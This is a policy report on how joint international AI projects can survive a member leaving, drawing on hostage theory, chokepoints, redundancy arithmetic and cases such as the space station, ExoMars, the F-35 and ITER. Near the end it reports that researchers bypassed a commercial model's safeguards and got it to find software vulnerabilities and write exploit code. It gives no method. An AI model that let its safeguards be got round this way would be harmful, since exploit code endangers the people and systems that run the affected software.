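# Designing joint international AI projects to withstand member withdrawal

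## What a joint AI project consists of, and how it can lose a member

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund, own and oversee the development of advanced AI models. The main reason to build one is cost. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, the data centres and electricity to run them (together known as compute), and more researchers than most countries have. Each state that joins and contributes is a member. A host member is a member with project data centres or offices on its territory.

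A project can lose a member when a government withdraws after an election, stops paying during a recession, comes under sanctions, or takes control of project equipment on its own soil. In this report, "departure" means the loss of a member by any route. The damage depends on what the member contributed and how quickly the others can replace it. No joint project at the frontier of AI has yet lost a member, so the evidence comes from space, nuclear, defence and scientific projects and applies to AI only by analogy.

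### What a project holds

When a member leaves a joint AI project, some of the project's assets stay where they are, some go with the departing member, and some end up in both places.

| Asset | Can the leaver take it back? | Can the leaver keep a copy? | Can anyone switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only unspent money, and only if the rules allow it | No | The payer can stop future payments |
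| Chips | Yes, if they stand on its territory | No | Whoever controls the site can; the supplier can also stop deliveries and support |
| Data centres | A host keeps the land and usually the buildings | No | Yes, by cutting power or network access |
| Model weights | No, if others hold copies | Yes | Only on computers that the project controls |
| Code | No, if others hold copies | Yes | No |
| Data | It can end future access | Yes | Yes, while the data stay on its own servers |
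| Know-how | No | Yes, in people's memories and notes | No |
| Staff | It can recall officials and may bar its citizens from the work | No | The project can cancel accounts and passes |

Chips and buildings can be in only one place, which gives whoever hosts them considerable control. Even if a project owns every chip in a data centre, it may need the host's cooperation to ship them out.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model, and they are easy to copy. A member that leaves with a full copy therefore loses only the later versions. Splitting custody of the weights among members is one way to address this.

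Know-how means the methods, code and experience that let people build such a model again. Documents capture part of it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which no treaty or court can make them forget. A member can close its data archive on the day it leaves, but the project still has the models it trained on that archive.

### What exists so far

The nearest thing to a joint AI project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the founders want an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. It will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners,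 including Schwarz Digits and the chip designer AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. This is large relative to the starting sum, so losing a company could matter as much as losing a state.

The participating countries also plan to provide access to public computing infrastructure, amounting to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training, and 100 million hours a year equals about 11,400 of them running continuously. Because the countries plan to provide only access, a state that left could presumably end it and keep its machines. The laboratory would lose computing time, but nobody would have to divide any property. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

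EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the European Union created by a decision in December 2022. An EDIC needs at least three member states, and a state must contribute money or something else useful to join as a voting member. Each member's liability for the consortium's debts is limited to its own contributions unless the statutes set it higher. The decision sets no notice period or charge for leaving. It leaves the procedure for changing membership and the ownership of infrastructure and intellectual property to each consortium's statutes. At EFAI's launch, the Commission had not yet approved the consortium, so EFAI had no exit terms in force.

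Those terms may stay out of public view even after approval. The Commission must publish a consortium's rules on its seat, duration, winding-up, liability and tax status, but need not publish its rules on membership. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up a consortium for digital commons at the request of France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands. Its annex covers the end of the whole consortium but not the departure of a single member. Once the consortium's debts are paid, what remains goes either to the members, in proportion to their accumulated contributions, or to another body that continues the work. A proportional split would suit cash and equipment better than a trained model, which is useless if its weights are divided.

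The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 to train open models across many sites and countries (AI Alliance, 2026). Its members are organisations, so it falls outside the strict definition of a joint AI project, although some have state support. The AI Alliance lists as members the Indian model developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA were to join for the next stage. The stated aim is a shared model that outperforms any other, from which each partner can build a version it fully owns.

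Training runs in a cycle. Each site trains the shared base model further on its own data, which never leave the site, and sends back only the changes in the weights. A central team reviews and merges these changes, then sends out the improved base. The purpose, according to the project's chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, is anti-capture: "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* records his remark from a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026.

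That principle protects a participant from the project, but the project also needs protection if a participant leaves and wants its contribution removed. At the same workshop, Dean Wampler of IBM discussed keeping a versioned history of contributions so that maintainers could roll back a single site's changes. Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, argued there that developers must be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data in case a government later wants the influence of some collection removed. Neither step looks easy late in a project, because each round of training builds on the merged results of earlier rounds.

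Tapestry's first technical evidence comes from tests that ended on 1 September 2026, in which sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together. The AI Alliance reports that when one site dropped off, the others kept training on the latest update they had. However, the experiment was small, and a lost connection can be restored. The tests also suggest how a longer absence might affect the result. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges between sites made the result about a third worse. A frontier-scale run is due no earlier than summer 2027, and only if the compute, data and capital are available.

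### What researchers propose

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a much larger undertaking, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

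The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

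Members would have votes in proportion to their equity. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States would decide them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not. Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore reach two-thirds with the votes of later members and outvote most of the other founders.

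The draft treaty has no clause on members leaving. MacAskill provides for one kind of departure, in which the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To guard against that, the leaders of all founding members would have access to shut-off switches, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights. The rules on good standing would also work as a kind of exit penalty. A former member that kept within the limits on training could still buy access to the project's models and receive a share of the profits. One that started its own frontier training run without permission would lose both, and the members would cut it out of trade in AI. Leaving would therefore do little harm to a state that has lost interest and much more to one that wants to compete. That seems a sensible arrangement, provided that the remaining members are strong enough to enforce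 the penalties.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the history of the original Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States preferred to negotiate with a small group for speed, and the terms favoured it. It started with 60.1 percent of the votes, its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, and a US company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return, the United States agreed to renegotiate. Talks opened in February 1969, the year the satellites reached every continent, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and set out a procedure for members that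 wanted separate satellite systems. Regional competitors grew during the 1980s, fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat's fixed date for new terms gave dissatisfied members a reason to wait rather than leave. MacAskill proposes the same approach for the AGI treaty, which would be interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members could also move their business to a regional system while keeping their seats, a gradual form of departure that a withdrawal clause would not cover. The comparison with AGI is limited, because the United States was willing to give up its majority in 1973 when satellites had become a fairly ordinary business. A government that believed it was close to AGI might be much less willing to make the same concession.

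Other proposals differ mainly in who would lead. Haydn Belfield has proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs. Researchers at Oxford have written a blueprint for "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but trail the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has called for a "CERN for AI", a European-led laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. Belfield's plan and MacAskill's would hardly survive the loss of the United States. The other two don't depend on it as a member, but they would probably still buy their chips from companies controlled by governments outside the project.

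### An example project

An invented project with five members, A to E, helps in comparing one departure with another. Its budget is €10 billion a year.

| Member | Share of budget | Payment per year | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €4.0 billion | Chips; hosts 50% of compute |
| B | 25% | €2.5 billion | Hosts 30% of compute |
| C | 15% | €1.5 billion | Hosts 20% of compute |
| D | 12% | €1.2 billion | Chip-making equipment |
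| E | 8% | €0.8 billion | Data and researchers |

The payments are a poor guide to how much the project depends on each member. D pays less than C, but A's factories cannot expand without D's machines, whereas other members could in time replace C's data centres. D is in a similar position to the Netherlands or Japan in MacAskill's plan. According to Forethought, such countries could press the United States to enter a joint project by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, bar their citizens from working on US-based AI projects, and close their markets to AI products. A departing member could make the same threats.

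### The kinds of departure

Withdrawal with notice is the most orderly kind. If B announces that it will leave in a year, the others have that year to find €2.5 billion in annual funding and another place to host 30 percent of the compute. Notice does much less to protect the weights, code and know-how, because B still has lawful access to them until the last day, and a long notice period gives it more time to copy and learn.

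Default is harder to identify, because the member stays in the project. Suppose C stops paying. The project loses €1.5 billion a year, but C still hosts a fifth of the compute and may still have its vote, so the others have reason to be patient with it. A member can also default in kind. A could pay in full and on time but deliver the chips six months late, and the others would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

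Suspension and sanctions both interrupt a member's dealings with the project. The project suspends a member under its own rules, usually for a breach and for a limited time. A sanction is a government's legal ban on dealing with a country, company or person, and the project may have no say in it. If A's government sanctioned E, A's companies might have to stop serving E's researchers while E remained a full member under the treaty. The immediate threat is to ongoing payments, chip deliveries, software updates and staff access, but E keeps anything it has already copied.

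When members expel another member, they risk losing whatever it controls, so expulsion is a usable penalty mainly against members that the project could do without. If the project expelled E, it would lose a supply of data, some researchers and 8 percent of its income. If it expelled A, it would lose half of its compute and its source of chips, so A has little reason to fear the threat of expulsion.

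In a seizure, a host member suddenly takes control of the data centre on its territory by sending in police, passing a law or obtaining a court order. B could gain 30 percent of the project's compute this way, along with any weights stored there in usable form and some hold over the staff on site. B would not have to withdraw first. It could call the seizure a temporary security measure and keep attending meetings.

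The last kind leaves every asset in place. A member stays in the project and pays its share, but votes against the budget, the next training run or the release of a model. If votes in the example project were proportional to payments and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, A could block them alone. B and D could block them together with 37 percent of the votes, while B and E, with 33 percent, would fall just short. EFAI may also acquire a party that can block decisions. The Commission has no vote in an EDIC, but if a centrally managed European Union programme contributes money, the Commission can veto decisions about the work that money funds.

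Intelsat had a partial remedy for this. Under the interim agreements, fourteen types of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent, according to Forethought. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if 60 days passed without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay a launch but could not block one that those three and the United States wanted. The United States could still block any of these decisions, because its consent was always necessary. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

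## Making members indispensable or replaceable

A member can stop a project by withholding a contribution as well as by voting. In the example project, D could withhold its chip-making machines. If nobody else makes such machines, they are a critical contribution, meaning one whose loss stops the project until the other members find a replacement.

Founders can arrange the work so that every member supplies something critical. All members then have a strong reason to stay, because none can finish the model alone, but any one of them can also stop the project. Alternatively, founders can pay for redundancy, with a second source or spare capacity for each contribution. A departure then does less damage, but a replaceable member gains less by staying and may leave more readily. MacAskill leans towards the first option in Forethought's AGI plan, where he picks some of the founders for their "hard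 power" over AI development.

### Hostages and hold-up

In economics, a hostage is something valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks an agreement. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) uses the idea to explain how companies make long-term deals that courts cannot fully enforce.

His argument starts with a supplier that can serve a buyer in two ways. It can use general-purpose equipment, or invest in specialised equipment that makes the product more cheaply but is worth little to anyone else. If the buyer cancels, the supplier loses the specialised investment. The buyer can promise not to cancel, but it loses nothing by breaking a promise alone. The supplier will therefore use the general-purpose equipment unless the buyer puts up a hostage, meaning something it would lose by cancelling. If the hostage is large enough, the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less to it than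 the remaining cost of making it. The supplier can then invest safely, and both sides share the savings.

A hostage also creates a danger, because the party holding it may provoke a breach to keep it. Williamson's solution is to pledge something that the giver values highly and the holder does not. By this reasoning, a data centre on another member's land makes a risky hostage, since the host could use the machines itself. Access to the next version of the model would work better, because a departing member would lose something valuable and the others would gain little by withholding it.

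Williamson also compares credible commitments with credible threats. Both depend mainly on irreversible, specialised investments, but commitments are reciprocal and protect a relationship, whereas a threat is one side's attempt to gain an advantage. In the example project, the same machines could support either a commitment or a threat. If D can sell them only to A, and A can buy them only from D, each holds a hostage from the other. If D has other customers, only A is exposed.

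That exposure makes hold-up possible, in which a member uses the others' dependence on its contribution to extract better terms. Hold-up can arise even when there was plenty of competition at the start. Williamson (1985) calls this shift from competition to dependence the "fundamental transformation". Suppose three countries made suitable machines when the project began, and A chose D and spent €400 million fitting its factories to D's design. Switching would now cost A another €400 million, so D can raise its total price by almost that much before switching becomes cheaper for A.

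The risk of a higher price can also discourage investment. If A expects D to exploit the situation, A may never fit its factories to D's machines, even though doing so would benefit everyone. Allison Carnegie applied this idea to governments in *States Held Hostage* (2014). A government may avoid investments that depend on another state if that state could later demand political concessions.

### Chokepoints

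Hold-up theory deals mainly with dependence between two parties. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines whole networks, such as those that carry payments or internet traffic.

Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to become unequal as they grow. New users connect to the services that already have the most users, and central organisations learn more than others, which attracts still more connections. A few hubs end up handling much of the traffic, and they are hard to displace because many users would have to move together. Most hubs are in a few rich countries, above all the United States. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

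To exploit a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could both collect information from financial messaging and exclude other states from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded.

SWIFT, the main system for messages between banks, shows how a joint project can create the kind of dependence it was meant to prevent. A group of European and American banks built it because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a chokepoint itself. A joint AI project could create the same dependence if every site sent its training updates through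 one centre, because the centre's host could see everyone's work and exclude any site. If there were two centres under different governments, those governments would have to act together to shut a member out completely.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried about dependence. They argued that vulnerability usually runs in both directions and that inequalities in networks should shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs persist at least in the short to medium term. An AI project might last only that long, so their argument seems the safer basis for planning. They make an exception for commodities that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure. Drezner's definition of weaponized interdependence in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) has a similar limit. It describes an actor gaining a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained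 system", and a member with a second supplier is no longer contained in this sense.

### What a member can demand

A simple model brings these ideas together. It needs four quantities:

- V is what a member gains by staying for the rest of the project, after paying its share.
- H is the hostage, or what the member forfeits by leaving.
- G is what it would gain by leaving, for example by selling to a rival project.
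- L is what its absence would cost the others.

The member stays if V + H is greater than G, and V + H − G is its net loss from leaving. If it threatens to leave unless the others grant a concession, they should concede no more than L. The threat is credible only if the member would lose less by leaving than it hopes to gain. A demand can therefore succeed only if it is greater than the member's net loss from leaving and no greater than L.

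The following figures for D are invented and in billions of euros.

| Situation | V | H | G | D's net cost of leaving | L | Demands that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is the only supplier | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | Between 3 and 9 |
| The project adds a second supplier | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Between 0.5 and 2 |
| It also doubles the hostage | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | None |

Adding a second supplier cuts the largest possible concession from €9 billion to €2 billion. It also takes orders and influence away from D, so the value of staying falls from €6 billion to €3.5 billion. D would still stay, but it would leave if a rival raised its offer by €1 billion, which it would not have done if it were the only supplier. A larger hostage restores D's reason to stay without giving it more power over the others, so redundancy and hostages work better together than either does alone.

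The model's assumptions favor the member making the threat. If the members bargain only once, a member that would lose €3 billion by leaving has no reason to go after the others refuse its demands. Its threat makes sense if it expects to bargain again and wants a reputation for carrying out threats. It can also take a cheaper step than leaving, such as slowing deliveries.

Uncertainty helps the member, however. If the others see a one-in-ten chance of losing €9 billion, they might reasonably pay up to €0.9 billion to remove the risk. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill similarly writes that the threats other countries could use to press the United States to join might not need to be particularly credible, because those countries would be asking for fairly little.

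### The chance of losing a critical contribution

Redundancy matters more as the number of critical members grows. Suppose a project depends on seven members, and each has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a given member stays for ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. The chance that all seven stay that long is 0.97^70, or about 12 percent.

If each contribution has two independent suppliers, the chance that both leave within ten years is 0.263 × 0.263, or about 7 percent, so at least one remains with a probability of 93.1 percent. The chance that all seven contributions keep at least one supplier is 0.931^7, or about 61 percent.

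| Arrangement for each of the seven contributions | Chance that none is lost in ten years |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 12% |
| Two suppliers | 61% |
| Three suppliers | 88% |
| Two suppliers that share a third of their risk | 39% |
| Two suppliers, with any loss made good by the start of the next year | 94% |

The results depend heavily on the yearly withdrawal rate of 3 percent, which is assumed rather than observed. With single suppliers, the chance of keeping all seven would be 49 percent if the rate were 1 percent and 3 percent if it were 5 percent. The calculation also treats the rate as constant, although a young project with little to show may be easier to leave than one about to finish a model.

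The assumption that suppliers leave independently is more doubtful. Two suppliers in the same military alliance might leave over the same war, and both might buy parts from the same company. In the fourth row of the table, each supplier's yearly risk is still about 3 percent, but an event with a 1 percent yearly chance would remove both. That cuts the chance of success from 61 to 39 percent. A second supplier under a different government, with its own sources of parts, is therefore worth much more than a second factory in the same country.

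The last row suggests that replacing a lost supplier quickly matters more than having a third. If the project always restores the pair by the next year, it loses the contribution only when both suppliers leave in the same year. To do so, it would need drawings, contracts and tested candidates ready before anyone leaves.

Redundancy might also make departures more common, as the model of D's choices predicts. But two suppliers would remain better than one in this calculation unless redundancy raised each supplier's yearly chance of leaving from 3 to about 7 percent. This is a wide margin, at least for projects whose main goal is to continue.

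Duplication, however, means paying for extra factories, tools and tests. Each supplier also makes fewer units and so learns more slowly, and more people see the designs. Suppose the seven contributions cost €1 billion a year each. A second set would cost another €7 billion a year, which is too much for a budget of €10 billion. If a reserve supplier could stay ready for a quarter of the full cost, reserves for all seven would cost €1.75 billion a year. Even that is more than C pays, so the project would probably duplicate only the contributions that would take longest to replace.

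### Russia and the space station

The International Space Station is a good test of interdependence because its partners built it so that it depends on each of them. According to NASA's *The International Space Station* (updated July 2024), Russia provides the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit and moves it away from debris. American gyroscopes control its day-to-day orientation, and American solar arrays add to the Russian segment's power. Each agency trains its crew to run its own segment. The two segments cannot operate separately, and taking them apart would be difficult and dangerous.

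Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, Spaceflight Now's *NASA official says U.S.-Russian partnership continues on space station* (2022) described the two sides as still working together. In April, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said normal cooperation depended on the West lifting its sanctions. Russia stayed in the partnership even though the sanctions remained. In July, Rogozin's successor, Yury Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the International Space Station after 2024. The Space Review reported that the Russian side complained about ageing modules, growing maintenance and the lack of further scientific benefit.

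Russia did not leave then either. In 2023 it committed to the station until 2028, and The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports a further extension announced in July 2026. The two countries have also worked out a joint programme for ending the station's flights in late 2030.

Interdependence probably helped to keep Russia in, but so did having no other station to go to. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the Russian segment, said in an interview covered by BusinessWorld that Russia had to stay until its own station was operating. He warned that if Russia stopped crewed flights for several years, it would struggle to recover what it had achieved. In the model's terms, G was small. The other members could have lost the whole station if Russia had left, yet its threats won no relief from sanctions, presumably because Russia would have lost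 its human spaceflight programme as well.

NASA meanwhile began to reduce its dependence on Russian spacecraft to raise the station's orbit. SpaceX's Dragon cargo craft first did this in a test on 8 November 2024, according to *SpaceX Dragon cargo capsule boosts ISS higher above Earth in key test*. A later Dragon carried a kit with two engines and six propellant tanks. Spaceflight Now's *Launch preview* put its capacity to raise the orbit at about 1.5 times that of a Russian Progress cargo ship. NASA reports that this Dragon raised the orbit five times between September and December 2025.

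Dragon replaces only part of the Russian contribution. Russian thrusters also control the station during dockings and take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. Russia agreed to stay longer even after the first American alternative had appeared. Partial redundancy evidently did not drive Russia to leave, although a full replacement might have.

A partner that nobody can replace can also endanger a project through poor maintenance, even if it intends to stay. A tunnel in the space station's Russian segment has leaked air since 2019, and *International Space Station leak crisis* (The News International, 2026) reports that NASA and Roscosmos disagreed over the tunnel's future. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (Billings, 2026) reports that in June 2026 NASA told its astronauts to shelter in a docked Dragon and prepare for a possible evacuation.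 They soon returned to normal work.

### ExoMars and its two lost partners

ExoMars, a European Space Agency (ESA) programme, lost two partners in ten years. Its rover, Rosalind Franklin, is meant to drill below the surface of Mars to look for signs of past life. NASA was the original main partner but withdrew in 2012 under budget pressure. ESA then turned to Roscosmos, which agreed to provide the launches and a platform to land the rover. The rover was due to leave in September 2022, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, ESA suspended the cooperation in March and ended it in July.

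ESA had built a nearly complete mission around equipment that only Russia was going to supply. Without Russia, it needed a new rocket, a new landing platform and new braking engines. NASA returned under an agreement in May 2024 (Wicho, 2024, *La ESA y la NASA retoman su colaboración*). Ten months later, Airbus was chosen to build the landing platform (Wicho, 2025, *Airbus construirá la nueva plataforma para el aterrizaje en Marte*).

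Lenta.ru's *США поставили Европе тормозные двигатели для миссии ExoMars* (2026) reports that NASA delivered the first braking engines in June 2026. The rover is now due to launch on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy no earlier than late 2028, at least six years behind the 2022 plan. Some of the delay is because good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, so a replacement part that is a few months late can delay the launch by two years.

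Dependence did not keep NASA or Roscosmos in ESA's ExoMars programme. In 2012 ESA needed NASA, but NASA could pursue its own Mars programme without ESA. In 2022 Roscosmos had more to lose, since the mission was close to launch, but ESA's members decided for reasons outside the project that they could no longer work with it. Roscosmos's potential loss could not prevent the break, because such a loss can influence only the party that would suffer it.

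ESA also replaced one dependence with another by relying on NASA for the rocket. *Un Falcon Heavy lanzará el rover europeo Rosalind Franklin hacia Marte* (Wicho, 2026) reports that NASA had left the mission before, and that in 2025 the Trump administration tried to abandon the new commitment to supply the rocket. The Falcon Heavy is the fourth rocket planned for the mission. ESA did at least bring one critical contribution under its members' control by choosing a European company for the platform. An AI project that lost a supplier would also be tempted to accept the fastest replacement, even from a country that had already proved unreliable.

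### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that several partner countries helped to fund and build under American leadership. The programme's head explained in *F-35 PEO* (Katz and Bertuca, 2019) that each partner received a share of the supply work roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft it was buying. A government that left would put its own industry's orders at risk, which gave it a reason to stay.

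Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles despite the threat of a large loss of jets and contracts, and the United States removed it from the F-35 programme in July 2019. Turkey lost its place even though it had helped pay for the aircraft's development, as Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule* notes.

Turkish companies made 1,005 parts for the F-35 and were the only suppliers of some of them. In April 2019, the programme's office expected that removing Turkey would slow the supply of parts within three months and delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years. By December 2019, the office had found new suppliers for every part. However, about 15 parts still had to reach the necessary production rate, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, quoted in Defense Mirror's *Turkey's F-35 Program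 Ouster*.

New suppliers had to pass tests to show that their parts matched the design. By December 2020, 95 percent of the aircraft parts and 76 percent of the engine parts had new sources that met this standard, according to GAO's 2021 audit, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The programme estimated the cost of setting up alternative suppliers at $108 million but had not yet negotiated prices with them. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Lankford (2021) noted that this was well within the sum Congress had provided. Turkey's head of defence procurement put the cost of the removal at up to $600 million, according to Daily Sabah.

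Even the higher figure is small compared with the programme's estimated acquisition cost of almost $398 billion. Turkey's gradual exit helped limit the damage. The Pentagon told the programme to stop placing new orders with Turkish companies in March 2020 but allowed it to accept parts already on order through 2022. Many F-35s arrived behind schedule in 2020, but GAO attributed those delays to faulty fasteners, fuel tank damage, parts shortages and the COVID-19 pandemic, so the effect of losing Turkey is hard to isolate.

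Interdependence did not keep Turkey in the programme, and it made removing Turkey modestly more expensive. The programme could recover because it owned or could obtain the designs, had money for new factories and was dealing with a partner whose companies still wanted to sell. A joint AI project could replace suppliers in the same way for cables, cooling systems and other parts that several companies can make. This would help much less if the lost member supplied leading chips or the machines to make them, because a new supplier might need many years to produce them.

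### ITER's shared manufacture

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, comes closer to planned redundancy. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute mostly by making components at home and shipping them to the site. In several cases, two or more members make the same type of component. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnets that surround the reactor chamber and Japan made nine. The reactor needs eighteen, so one is a spare. Europe and South Korea share the work on the chamber's nine steel sectors.

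ITER's members divided the work largely because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. This increased costs and made it harder to fit parts from different factories together, but it also had some of the benefits of redundancy. When Europe fell behind on its sectors of the reactor chamber, South Korea could take over two of them because it was already making sectors of its own.

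However, dividing a task among members does not provide a backup. The chamber needs all nine sectors, so a member that withheld even one could stop the assembly. The others would be protected only if another factory had the drawings, tools and free capacity to make the missing sector. Some large components had only one maker. Russia, for example, was solely responsible for one of the ring-shaped magnets, which it delivered in early 2023, about a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

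Russia has remained a member of ITER, and this may be more because of what it receives than because the others need its magnet. Each member except the European Union pays roughly a ninth or less of the construction costs but gets access to all of the project's technology. In the model, this makes V large compared with the payment. Sharing technology this way would also be an attractive way to keep members in an AI project, because it gives each member a reason to stay without giving it a new way to threaten the others.

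Computing power is easier to share than a reactor chamber. If the example project lost C's data centres, it would have a fifth less compute but could continue more slowly, provided its software could run on the remaining sites. It would not have that option if it lost D's machines, so it should spend its limited money for redundancy on a second source for them first. Until that second source is ready, which would take years, the other members would have to keep D by making membership valuable to it, and accept that D could demand a good deal in return.

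## Depending on one member's chips, export licences and hardware support

If D withheld its chip-making machines from the example project, A's factories could keep running for a time on the machines they already have. A could do harm much faster, because its government could stop chip deliveries, software updates and repairs on the day it signed an order. It could also bar the other members' researchers from using the models. The United States holds A's position in the real supply chain, and in June 2026 it used part of that power to cut off foreign users of two American models.

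### Who can interrupt the supply

A training cluster is thousands of chips that work together on one model. Governments can interrupt its supply mainly through export licences, which are permissions to send controlled goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The timings below are rough estimates for a project without its own stocks.

| Link | Main suppliers | Governments with power over it | When the project would feel a cut-off |
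|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | United States | At once, for new orders |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, United States | Within weeks or months |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands, United States | After a year or more, or sooner if ASML stopped servicing its machines |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea, United States | Within months, as chipmakers used up their stocks |
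| Networking | Nvidia and Broadcom (United States) | United States | At once, for new clusters |
| Drivers and firmware, the software that operates the chips | The chip's designer | United States | At once, for updates and technical help |
| Spare parts | The chip's designer and server makers | United States and the server makers' home countries | Gradually, as parts fail |

The Netherlands has required national licences for some of ASML's machines since September 2023, and Japan has controlled 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023. Taiwan and South Korea can restrict strategic exports under their foreign trade laws. The United States appears in every row because its foreign direct product rule covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence to go to Germany. The law firm Morrison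 Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips.

China would probably not be a member of such a project, but it has power over the raw materials. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

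### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched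 off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

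*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers that Lutnick's department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a company by letter that certain exports need a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in particular countries.

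Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

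Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and relied on its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The case was still pending a week later, when the government lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic.

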